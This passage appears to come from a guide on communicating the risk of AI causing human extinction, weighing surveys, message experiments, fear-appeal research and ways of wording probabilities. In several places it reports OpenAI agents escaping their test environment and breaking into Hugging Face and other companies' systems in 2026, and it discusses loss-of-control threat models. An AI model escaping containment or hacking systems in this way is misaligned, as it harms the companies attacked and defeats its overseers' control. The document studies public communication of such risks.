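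*"In a December 2024 survey of about 1,500 AI researchers, half put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more, but far more of them were seriously concerned about false information than about an AI catastrophe."* This version is longer and duller than the others, but it gives the date, so readers can see that the answers came before the summer of 2026, and it limits the claim to the people surveyed. It includes both parts of the extinction question. It also reports the researchers' other concerns, because readers might otherwise assume that the researchers think about little besides extinction. If there is space for another sentence, it should mention that nine in ten of the people invited did not reply.

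A radio bulletin needs a shorter version. "In one large survey, half the AI researchers who answered put the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10 per cent or more" takes about eight seconds to read aloud. It leaves out the date and the comparison with false information, which a presenter can add if asked. "Who answered" and "or a similar disaster" should stay, because the sentence would overstate the survey's findings without them.

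## Choosing between extinction and present harms as the subject

Some critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Some campaigners who do fear extinction would still rather talk about jobs and children, because they think extinction leaves most people unmoved. There is now some evidence on both of these claims about how audiences react.

### The distraction hypothesis

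In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debate handles such risks, cites the editorial alongside a Washington Post article from a week later, in which critics complained of an obsession with "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that extinction might attract more attention because books about superintelligent machines contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to talk about. The scholar added that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

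Critics who say that extinction warnings distract from present harms don't always specify whose attention they mean. A reader might worry less about biased hiring software after an article on rogue AI, if people can only worry about so much at once. An editor has one front page, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of sessions. The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, was concerned with policymakers' attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate problems, though it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would presumably rather discuss hypothetical future systems than answer for the ones they sell.

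### What headlines did to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about individual readers in three survey experiments. The experiments took place in 2024 and had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't pick new ones to suit the results.

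The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. In February the researchers asked only about capability. They came to suspect that the answers mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in May and about all three in June.

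The catastrophe headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. A rise of 0.25 would result if a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest did not change their ratings. When the researchers used a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31, about half as large relative to the length of the scale.

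If talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should rate those harms lower than those who read nothing. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold three or four would look like real effects even if the headlines had done nothing.

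| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

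Only one of the seven results goes the way the critics predicted. In May, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would have less impact, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment is more reliable because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, rather than one chosen at random as in May. Its unadjusted p-value for impact (0.45) implies a 95 per cent range from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. But half the participants in May were British and none in June were, so the June experiment could have missed a distraction effect confined to Britain.

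Hoes and Gilardi also found that people worried more about present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. People rated present harms higher on capability and likelihood, but rated the two about equally on impact. Taken literally, the impact ratings are strange, because they would make the end of humanity no more significant than biased decisions or lost jobs. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room at the top, or perhaps people had something milder than extinction in mind. Either way, people seem to worry more about present harms because they think those harms are more probable. Few people who fear extinction would disagree, because many of these harms are already happening.

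The experiments measured how five headlines affected readers within minutes. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but an editor with one front page or a legislator with one afternoon has to give one subject less room to fit in the other. To test whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms, researchers would have to count news stories, committee hearings or research grants on present harms before and after extinction became prominent, and rule out other causes of any change. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument himself, said when the study appeared that he had been wrong about it. Nobody has measured whether distraction occurred among advocacy groups, but his informed opinion was that it probably hadn't, because those worried about catastrophe and those worried about present harms had often benefited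 from each other's work since 2023.

A communicator can therefore mention extinction to an ordinary audience with little risk of making people care less about deepfakes or hiring software. This doesn't settle whether a newspaper should put extinction on its front page every week.

### The campaigners' case for jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the objection that extinction fails to move people. Its writers, from the Centre for Future Generations (a European think tank), the Seismic Foundation and the campaigning agency Blue State, take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to press governments for safety rules. They argue that three years of prominent warnings have not created a movement to do this. They judge messages by whether they mobilise people, so a message could do well in their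 test without helping anyone to understand AI.

A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question displayed four messages at random, and respondents chose the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, seeing each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate everything as important.

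Messages about jobs came first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". According to the text, it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

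The method ranks messages against one another but can't show whether any of them works. Someone who has to pick the least compelling of four will pick one even if all four would have persuaded her to sign. Without a group that saw no message, we can't tell whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act, less willing, or neither. Respondents were also judging what would persuade them, which people often do poorly. Each theme had three messages, so one weak message could pull down a theme's average, and this seems to have happened to mental health. A message about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real" scored so low that without it the theme's average rose to zero, the score of a message chosen as best and worst equally often.

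Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction should be a poor subject:

- **Avoidance of thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people anxious. They defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding on more tightly to what they already believe.
- **Poor intuition for exponential growth.** In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that. By the twentieth square he owes more than half a million. People who underestimate such growth will also underestimate how quickly AI could advance if it began to improve itself.
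- **No link to oneself.** People remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The paper tested none of the three explanations. It describes its use of the theories as "inferential" and acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence from AI. The ranking fits the third explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that people think job losses are more likely than extinction.

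Some of the paper's results count against its explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are as clear a reminder of death as messages about extinction, yet they did better than three other themes. As evidence that people respond to stories about AI, the paper cites a surge in Google searches after news of teenagers' suicides, which is also about death. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although most of them are presumably retired and have no child at home. Messages about children came second among people who aren't parents. These respondents may have been thinking of their families or of other people's, but that is a very loose sense of a link to oneself.

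In focus groups, the same researchers found that people care about losing work to AI but rarely see it as a reason for political action, which is a drawback for a campaign about jobs. People tend to think they are responsible for retraining or protecting their own position, so a worried reader might take a course rather than sign a petition. Focusing on jobs could also make AI a partisan issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation, begin by noting that new technologies have often caused political conflict but that AI has not yet become strongly polarising.

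### Why people turned the extinction warning down

Surveys from 2023 suggest more ordinary reasons why extinction is a weak subject. In April that year, before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to effective altruism, polled 2,444 American adults. Asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent picked nuclear war and about 4 per cent picked AI, which ranked below every other specific cause on the list, including an asteroid impact. Nine per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22 per cent thought so for fifty years. In their daily lives, 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI.

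In a later survey by the same group, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The 59 and 4 per cent figures are compatible, just as someone can want the government to prepare for a pandemic and still think nuclear war more likely to cause human extinction. But together they suggest that most people endorsed the statement when a pollster showed it to them and otherwise gave AI little thought.

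Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers the 31 per cent who disagreed this time. The most common reason, in 36 per cent of their comments, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Another 23 per cent said AI would not cause extinction, and about 22 per cent said it was not a threat yet. Fewer than one in ten argued that people would always control AI, and 5 per cent said it was not sentient or sophisticated enough to do harm.

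People are unlikely to write "I prefer not to think about death" on a questionnaire, and the researchers cautioned that respondents may make up their stated reasons after the fact. The answers are still useful to communicators. Many respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, which they thought more serious, so some of them might have accepted a warning about AI that made no comparison. Someone who expects slow, steady progress would say "not yet", so that answer gives a little indirect support to the explanation about exponential growth. It is also the answer most likely to have changed since agents broke into companies' systems in the summer of 2026.

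The statement that AI isn't sentient is true, but it can mislead readers about extinction risk. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested five short definitions of AI on 250 people, giving each person one. Afterwards, people better understood what AI does, but they had answered the same questions twice and every group received a definition, so practice may account for some of the improvement. One of the two most effective definitions added that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". That wording would suit a leaflet about biased software. In a leaflet about extinction, it could suggest that an AI without awareness can't be dangerous, but the argument for existential risk depends on what a system pursues and how capable it is, whether or not it is conscious.

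### Longer articles and newer messages

People form some of their opinions from texts longer than headlines and slogans. In May 2024, American researchers gave 877 people a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI and 829 people an article of similar length on its benefits. A control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition. The articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. The one on risks warned, for instance, that students might no longer learn to write.

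The article on risks evidently affected readers more than the article on benefits. On seven-point scales, it lowered their expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care and the rest of their lives by 0.80 points, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks also reduced the belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits had no significant effect on support for regulation. Scientists in particular should be concerned that the article on risks also made readers 0.22 points less confident that science solves problems without creating new ones.

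The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so the figures describe fairly attentive readers. The control group lost nobody this way because it had no article to read. It was also 50% larger than each of the other groups, and if the exclusions caused that difference, the groups may not have been fully comparable. The study doesn't show whether extinction or present harms would be the better subject, because it tested a bundle of everyday risks against benefits and had no article about extinction. It does show that a few hundred words about ordinary harms can shift what people want governments to do.

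A single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" had much less effect in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an American experiment from 2021. Support for developing AI was 55 per cent among those who read the warning, 58 per cent among those who read no message and 59 per cent among those who read a hopeful one. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The two experiments asked different questions at least three years apart, so the length of the message may not fully explain the difference in effect.

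Little of the message research from 2026 compares messages about extinction with messages about other subjects. FrameWorks Institute published its report in May, but its three survey experiments, with 7,867 Americans, ran from July 2022 to March 2023. Every message they tested was about understanding AI and its biases. The report's recommendation to move away from "inevitable harms" is sensible for messages about bias, but applying it to extinction would require other evidence.

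The only test here conducted after the Hugging Face break-in comes from Engagious, an American message-testing firm. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they followed a message. The sequence that worked in all the groups started with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment and hacked others, and finally to possible future catastrophes. The break-in may provide what Trippenbach and colleagues said extinction lacked, a real event to which people can attach an abstract danger. But focus groups are small, and without random assignment nobody can tell whether the order mattered or whether the break-in alone would have had the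 same effect.

### Talking about jobs when the worry is extinction

A campaigner who worries most about extinction might read these results and write a leaflet about call-centre jobs. Even if every sentence in it is true, her readers will assume she wrote it because of jobs, and some would feel used if they learned otherwise.

There is a decent defence of what she did. All communicators select what to say, and starting with what an audience already cares about is ordinary good manners. A doctor may begin with the cough that brought the patient in and discuss the smoking later. Trippenbach and colleagues also give a reason to think the leaflet would serve her real purpose. Public anger about a present harm, such as a chatbot's part in a suicide, can lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against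 catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They published this strategy openly and urge campaigners to link each everyday harm to the need for general rules.

The argument has an acknowledged weak point. Lawmakers might respond to the suicides only with age limits for chatbots. Someone who joined because of jobs could be satisfied with retraining or a tax on automation, and neither keeps a powerful AI under human control. As Entman's account of framing would predict, readers take on a writer's choice of remedy along with her choice of problem. People who joined because of jobs also have no reason to stay if employment holds up.

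The paper's advice on vivid stories is harder to defend. It explains that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, so the story of one teenager's death makes such deaths seem more frequent than they may be. It then recommends such stories for raising the profile of AI "regardless of how common they may be". A communicator who tells a true story in order to inflate people's estimates is causing fear beyond the evidence, which is hysteria in the sense used here. Adding how many such cases are known would correct much of the error, but it would probably also make the story less effective, so campaigners may be tempted to leave the number out.

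Secrecy is also risky in practice. Journalists have already asked whether the extinction warnings were a marketing ploy, and a leaked memo showing that a campaign about jobs was really about something else would confirm the suspicion. The evidence on distraction also gives campaigners one less reason to hide their real concern, since mentioning extinction does not reliably make people care less about present harms. The campaigner could write: "I'm worried about what AI will do to jobs in this town, and even more worried that we could lose control of it altogether. Independent safety tests won't save every job, but they are a first step toward keeping control." This takes only two sentences, and readers who think loss of control is far-fetched can still support her on jobs.

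The same standard applies to a speaker who thinks extinction very unlikely but leads with it because it gets more coverage than biased software.

### Matching the subject to the aim

The table below shows which subject the evidence favours for each aim, though none of the evidence is strong. No team compared how well people understood messages about extinction and messages about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether participants signed a petition, but their article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

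| Aim | Subject the evidence favours | Main evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing people about existential risk | Extinction, stated openly, with present harms alongside it | Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent loss of concern about present harms | Moderate that it does not distract readers; no test of whether they understand the argument |
| Raising concern about extinction | Extinction | Hoes and Gilardi: a rise of about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in two experiments | Moderate, but the effect is small and measured within minutes |
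| Raising concern about AI in general | Everyday harms, in a full article | The American experiment of May 2024 with mock news articles | Moderate for the effect of the article; no comparison with extinction |
| Moving people to act | Jobs and children | Trippenbach and colleagues: people's own ranking of 18 messages | Weak: campaigners ran the test, with no control group and no measure of real action |
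| Winning support for safeguards against catastrophe | Present harms first, then real incidents, then catastrophe | Engagious: focus groups in summer 2026 | Very weak: small groups and no random assignment |

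## Wording a grave and uncertain risk

A communicator who decides to write about extinction still has to choose how alarming to be. Of two people with the same view of the danger, one might write "AI will kill us all" and the other "advanced AI may pose serious challenges". Yudkowsky and Soares think the mild wording misleads people about something they urgently need to know. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the alarming wording goes well beyond the evidence and encourages bad policy.

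### The case for plain alarm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gave three reasons for warning bluntly of extinction. The first is that many other organisations already take a diplomatic approach, and MIRI says many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public. The second is that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. The third is that nobody will support a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown without hearing the full reason for it. MIRI accepted that some people would dismiss it or stop inviting it.

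Soares argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that softened warnings also fail politically. His example is SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary business regulation, because people who expected everyone to die were unlikely to respond by asking companies for annual safety reports. He concedes that the episode fits both views.

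He puts more weight on early reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied. Nobody gave similar readers a milder book, so the praise may not be due to bluntness.

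### The case for restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, criticise the probability estimates behind the warnings. An insurer can count past car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction through AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike from physics and thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and they differ widely. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 still ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent, and the median among forecasting specialists was 0.38 per cent.

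Track records can't settle which forecaster to believe. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. She exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, yet common scoring rules barely penalise her because her figure is less than one percentage point too high. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect this exaggeration under one rule and a trillion under another.

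*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence leads governments towards restricting powerful AI to a few companies. Many products would then depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would expose every product built on it. The essay favours strengthening society's defences, such as computer security. It also argues that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A related essay from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that governments find it easier to justify action against AI companies than measures affecting society at large.

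Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that research might show the risk to be zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risk of catastrophic misalignment to be low partly because companies will not let an AI make important decisions until it has behaved well in less important work. The break-in at Hugging Face, though far from a catastrophe, weakens this argument because the agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had given them important work.

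If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, it is hard to see how they can know that restricting AI would increase it. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a principle about government and doesn't depend on how AI behaves.

### How much of the dispute is about wording

Most of this dispute is about how large the risk is, which research on wording can't settle. Even if both sides agreed on 5 per cent, they could still disagree about whether blunt warnings make people listen or turn away, and whether readers understand percentages. Experiments can help to answer those questions.

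The two sides agree about communication more than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor call the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction "admirably blunt", although they reject its substance. Soares says he uses "cowardice" to mean weak content, and concedes that a speaker who seems arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash.

"Softening" can mean hiding one's view or expressing genuine doubt. A speaker who expects extinction but talks only of "challenges" is hiding her view, while one who thinks the chance is one in ten and says so is stating hers accurately. But a sincere claim can still be poorly supported. A speaker who is convinced that AI will kill everyone can accurately say, "I'm convinced that AI will kill everyone." If she says only "AI will kill everyone," she presents her belief as established, when most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys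 think it unlikely.

Calm wording can mislead too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the word "normal" may have led some readers to misunderstand them, and say they never meant to trivialise the task of adapting to AI. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have signalled that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. They chose a somewhat less accurate title to make their position clear, and people who write warnings face the same temptation.

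### What fear does to an audience

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. The best-known account of how such messages work is the communication scholar Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises. A reader first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it worries her, she considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If she believes it would work and she could do it, she tries to deal with the danger. Otherwise she deals with her fear, by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing the danger down. On this account, a warning that "everyone will die and nothing can stop it" is very likely to fail, because it frightens readers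 and tells them that no action would work.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this and other theories by pooling 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one was more inclined to follow the advice than about 61 per cent of the people who saw a milder message or none.

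Efficacy information helped, but less than Witte's model would suggest. Messages that included it had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without it. Frightening messages therefore did some good on average even without efficacy information, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired. But results varied greatly between studies, and averages can hide exceptions. In Smalec and Klingle's work on bulimia, the effect was −0.60 without efficacy information and 1.40 with it, though each comparison had only 22 people. The dispute has continued since 2015. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes how Kok and colleagues revived it by arguing that fear appeals work only in very rare cases.

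Making a message more frightening doesn't seem to help beyond a certain point. In the 21 samples that allowed a proper comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05, with a 95 per cent range from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest gain or loss is possible. A writer who has already said that everyone might die therefore has little reason to describe how. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested three predictions from terror management theory about messages that mention death, and found no support for any of them. This counts against Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that reminders of death explain why extinction does poorly as a campaign theme.

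In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Frightening messages worked better when they said that the recommended action was effective, but telling people that they were able to do it (self-efficacy) had no detectable effect. The evidence on self-efficacy is thin, because only one of the experiments varied it separately. The evidence for efficacy information in general is stronger. In 19 comparisons from experiments that deliberately varied it, frightening messages that included it did better by 0.79 standard deviations.

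### When no reader can avert the danger

About 80 per cent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health. A smoker can reduce her own risk by quitting, and a traveller can reduce his by getting a vaccine, but nobody can protect herself from extinction this way. Messages about the environment are the closest comparison, since they also concern dangers people can only avert together, but the evidence on them is mixed. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, based on 13 samples, while Bigsby and Albarracín found only 0.06 for the environment, based on 11 comparisons.

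Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes among the outcomes they counted, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín counted only intentions and behaviour, which may partly explain why their results differ. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one study in the review measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine. A warning about AI might therefore make people more concerned without leading them to do anything.

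These studies also count a message as successful if people move towards its advice, whether or not their beliefs become more accurate. A leaflet that convinced everyone that extinction was certain could score very well. The finding that fear appeals don't backfire is therefore some reassurance for a campaigner who wants signatures, but it is much less useful to a teacher who wants students to understand the risk.

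Nobody appears to have tested Witte's model on AI extinction by showing people the same warning with and without a credible account of what could be done. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised concern about extinction, and the one-sentence warning from 2021 hardly changed support for developing AI, but neither experiment tested the effect of adding such an account.

The health research suggests that explaining why an action would help matters more than telling readers what they can do. "Contact your representative" gives only the action. A fuller version might be: "Governments could require companies to report dangerous incidents and protect employees who raise the alarm. That could reveal some problems before they become disasters, though nobody knows how many." The Knight essay lists incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies that would help whatever happens with AI,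 so people with very different estimates of the risk could support them. MIRI asks governments to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development if they later decide to. A writer who thinks only a shutdown would be enough should say so, because presenting incident reporting as the solution would give readers confidence that she doesn't have.

### Numbers, words and trust

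In its reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" to mean one below 10 per cent. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked people what they took such words to mean in sentences from the reports. Readers gave numbers much closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Their estimates were closer to the intended meanings when the sentences gave the numbers beside the words, and a later study in 24 countries found the same.

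When a writer considers a danger remote, this kind of misreading adds alarm. If Richards and colleagues meant one in a million by "extremely unlikely", a reader who takes the phrase to mean one in ten will think the danger is a hundred thousand times more likely than they meant. Writing "extremely unlikely, less than one in a million" would prevent the mistake.

People can also misread numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. They would call someone an optimist only if their figure was about a thousandth of that or less, roughly one in 7,000. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers turn back into vague fears. They think everyone should stop pretending to quantify the risk.

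Their example supports giving the number. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how far her idea of optimism was from their own. It would be better to give the number and say what kind of number it is. "One in twenty" may be easier to picture than "5 per cent", and a writer can add that this is slightly less than the chance of four heads in a row. But everyone knows the odds of a coin toss, so the comparison should illustrate only the estimate's size, not its reliability.

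A single number can also hide the reasoning behind it. Suppose a researcher gives the argument that humans will lose control of AI a 10 per cent chance of being right, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it is right and none if it isn't. Her overall estimate is 5 per cent, but it would rise to 50 per cent if research confirmed the argument and fall to zero if research refuted it. She would tell the public much more by saying "My estimate is 5 per cent, but it depends mostly on whether one argument is right" than by giving the number alone.

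Communicators often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, sometimes with a statement of uncertainty. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. This supports writing "between 3 and 7 per cent" rather than "experts aren't sure". But the figures in the experiments described existing conditions, and the ranges were fairly narrow. It is unknown whether people would react as mildly to a forecast ranging from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

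Readers also need to know who made an estimate, what period it covers and what it assumes. In the forecasting tournament, the median estimates of AI experts and forecasting specialists differed by a factor of eight for the same event and deadline. A 5 per cent chance over the next decade is more urgent than a 5 per cent chance over a century. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but an AI forecaster can't leave people out in the same way, because people build the AI and decide how carefully to test it. The forecaster should therefore say whether she expects today's precautions to continue or improve. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", and a headline that quotes only "Everyone Dies" presents a conditional warning as an unconditional prediction.

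### Rewriting one sentence

The claim "AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone" comes from the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The table shows how to improve the claim's wording step by step.

| New wording | What the change repairs | What doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| "AI researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 per cent." | "Has" made a judgement sound like a measured property of AI. | Readers may think that researchers agree. |
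| "In a 2023 survey, half the AI researchers who answered put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 per cent or more. Answers ran from 0 to 100." | It shows the disagreement and limits the claim to those who answered. | The survey did not ask only about everyone dying. |
| "… put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 per cent or more." | It describes the event the researchers were judging. | Nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent was for extinction alone. |
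| "… The question set no deadline and did not say what precautions to assume." | It stops readers from supplying a period or a condition of their own. | Each researcher may have imagined a different one. |
| "In a December 2024 survey, half … at 10 per cent or more." | It replaces an old figure with the latest one. | The rise may reflect who replied, or a shift between round numbers, as well as greater worry. |

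With a plain statement of what kind of number this is, the result might read:

"Nobody can calculate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take power from it. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, half of those who answered gave a best guess of 10 per cent or more, and the rest gave a lower figure. The question did not specify a time frame or what precautions to assume."

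A writer with little space should cut the remark about precautions before she cuts "best guess." If she wants readers to act, she should also say what could reduce the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor would still object, because they think surveying researchers and reporting a combined figure misinforms people. The figure shows how worried the respondents were but not whether they were right. A writer with more space should therefore explain the argument that people could lose control of AI and the main objections to it, so that readers have something to judge besides a number.

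MIRI would presumably object that 10 per cent is far too low. A speaker who agrees with MIRI can say, "I believe that AI built with today's methods would kill everyone. Most researchers who answered a 2024 survey put the chance much lower, and here is why I think they are wrong." A sceptic can say just as plainly, "I think the chance is well under 1 per cent. Half the researchers in that survey said 10 per cent or more, and here is why I disagree."

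## Keeping the subject from dividing people by party

Most Americans in both main parties want the government to keep AI under human control, but in 2026 Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how serious its risks are and how far to trust the companies that build it. People who warn about extinction raise all three issues when they describe the danger, say who is responsible and, often, ask for a law. They therefore need to know which parts of their message already divide people by party.

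### How far apart the parties are

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Democrats were at first less concerned than Republicans. In 2021, 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and in 2023, 46 per cent were, compared with about 59 per cent of Republicans. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that by June 2025 the figures were 51 per cent for Democrats and 50 per cent for Republicans. They were nearly equal because concern had been rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans, and the two trends had just crossed.

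Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the national figure was 52 per cent a year later. Such a small change could hide a growing gap between the parties, because a rise in worry among Democrats would offset a fall among Republicans.

Polls that asked other questions in 2026 generally found Democrats more worried. Newsmax reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March, in which Republicans split evenly between positive and negative views of AI while most Democrats were negative. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a gap about as wide in September, as did an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Talking Points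 Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives the results of a survey of 1,000 adults on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on.

| When | What people said | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% | Pew Research Center |
| February–March 2026 | Have a negative view of AI | 33% | 56% | Newsmax |
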